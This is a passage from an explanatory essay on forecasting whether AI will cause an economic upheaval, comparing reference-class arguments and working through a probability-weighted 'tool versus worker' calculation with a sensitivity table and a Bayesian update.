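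Strictly, the doubling gives the expected number of such changes, which is 0.3. If they arrive at random, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. The bigger weakness is that Astral Codex Ten relies on only two events and assumes that the future will bring as much progress per lifetime as the recent past. The result also depends on where the logarithmic scale starts. Even so, Astral Codex Ten clearly has the stronger argument, because nobody would expect nuclear weapons to be as likely in 184,000 BC as in the twentieth century.

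Neither calculation contains any information about AI. Alexander acknowledges this, noting that the chance of being born in Los Angeles is only 0.05%, but that anyone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. His estimate removes one reason for dismissing a very large change as absurd, and deBoer's warning about self-importance is still worth remembering when judging the evidence.

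### Giving weight to two classes

A forecaster who can't decide between classes can give each one a probability. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will behave like a tool and a 20% chance that it will behave like a worker. Suppose also that the chance of an upheaval within ten years is 5% if AI behaves like a tool and 60% if it behaves like a worker, where an upheaval is a change in work or growth larger than any in living memory. The 60% is well below 100% because licences, liability and opposition would slow AI workers too. All four probabilities are invented for illustration.

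chance of upheaval = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 4% + 12% = 16%

Three quarters of the total comes from the class the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. A forecaster who used only the likelier class would estimate 5%, about a third of what their own assumptions imply. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of upheaval |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 16% |
| Weight on "worker" falls to 0.1 | 10.5% |
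| Weight on "worker" rises to 0.4 | 27% |
| Chance of upheaval from a tool doubles to 10% | 20% |
| Chance of upheaval from a worker halves to 30% | 10% |

More research on light bulbs and refrigerators could refine only the 5% estimate, and doubling that estimate would add just four points. The weight on "worker" and the 60% estimate matter more, but the historical record is least informative about them.

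Narayanan and Kapoor warn against looking for a middle ground between their view and the AI Futures Project's, because the two rest on different accounts of how technology affects society and a mixture may contradict itself. That warning applies to combining parts of both accounts, but someone unsure which account is right can consistently give each a probability, as a doctor might with two diagnoses. However, the 16% chance of upheaval is an average across two quite different futures, and the chance isn't 16% in either of them.

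New evidence can change the weights. Suppose an AI system ran a small business for a year with no human help, and that this was twice as likely if AI belongs with workers as if it belongs with tools. The odds on "worker" would double from 1:4 to 1:2, raising its weight from 20% to 33% and the chance of upheaval from 16% to about 23%. The weight on "worker" would fall if AI spent a year passing harder tests but businesses still needed as many people to install and supervise it.
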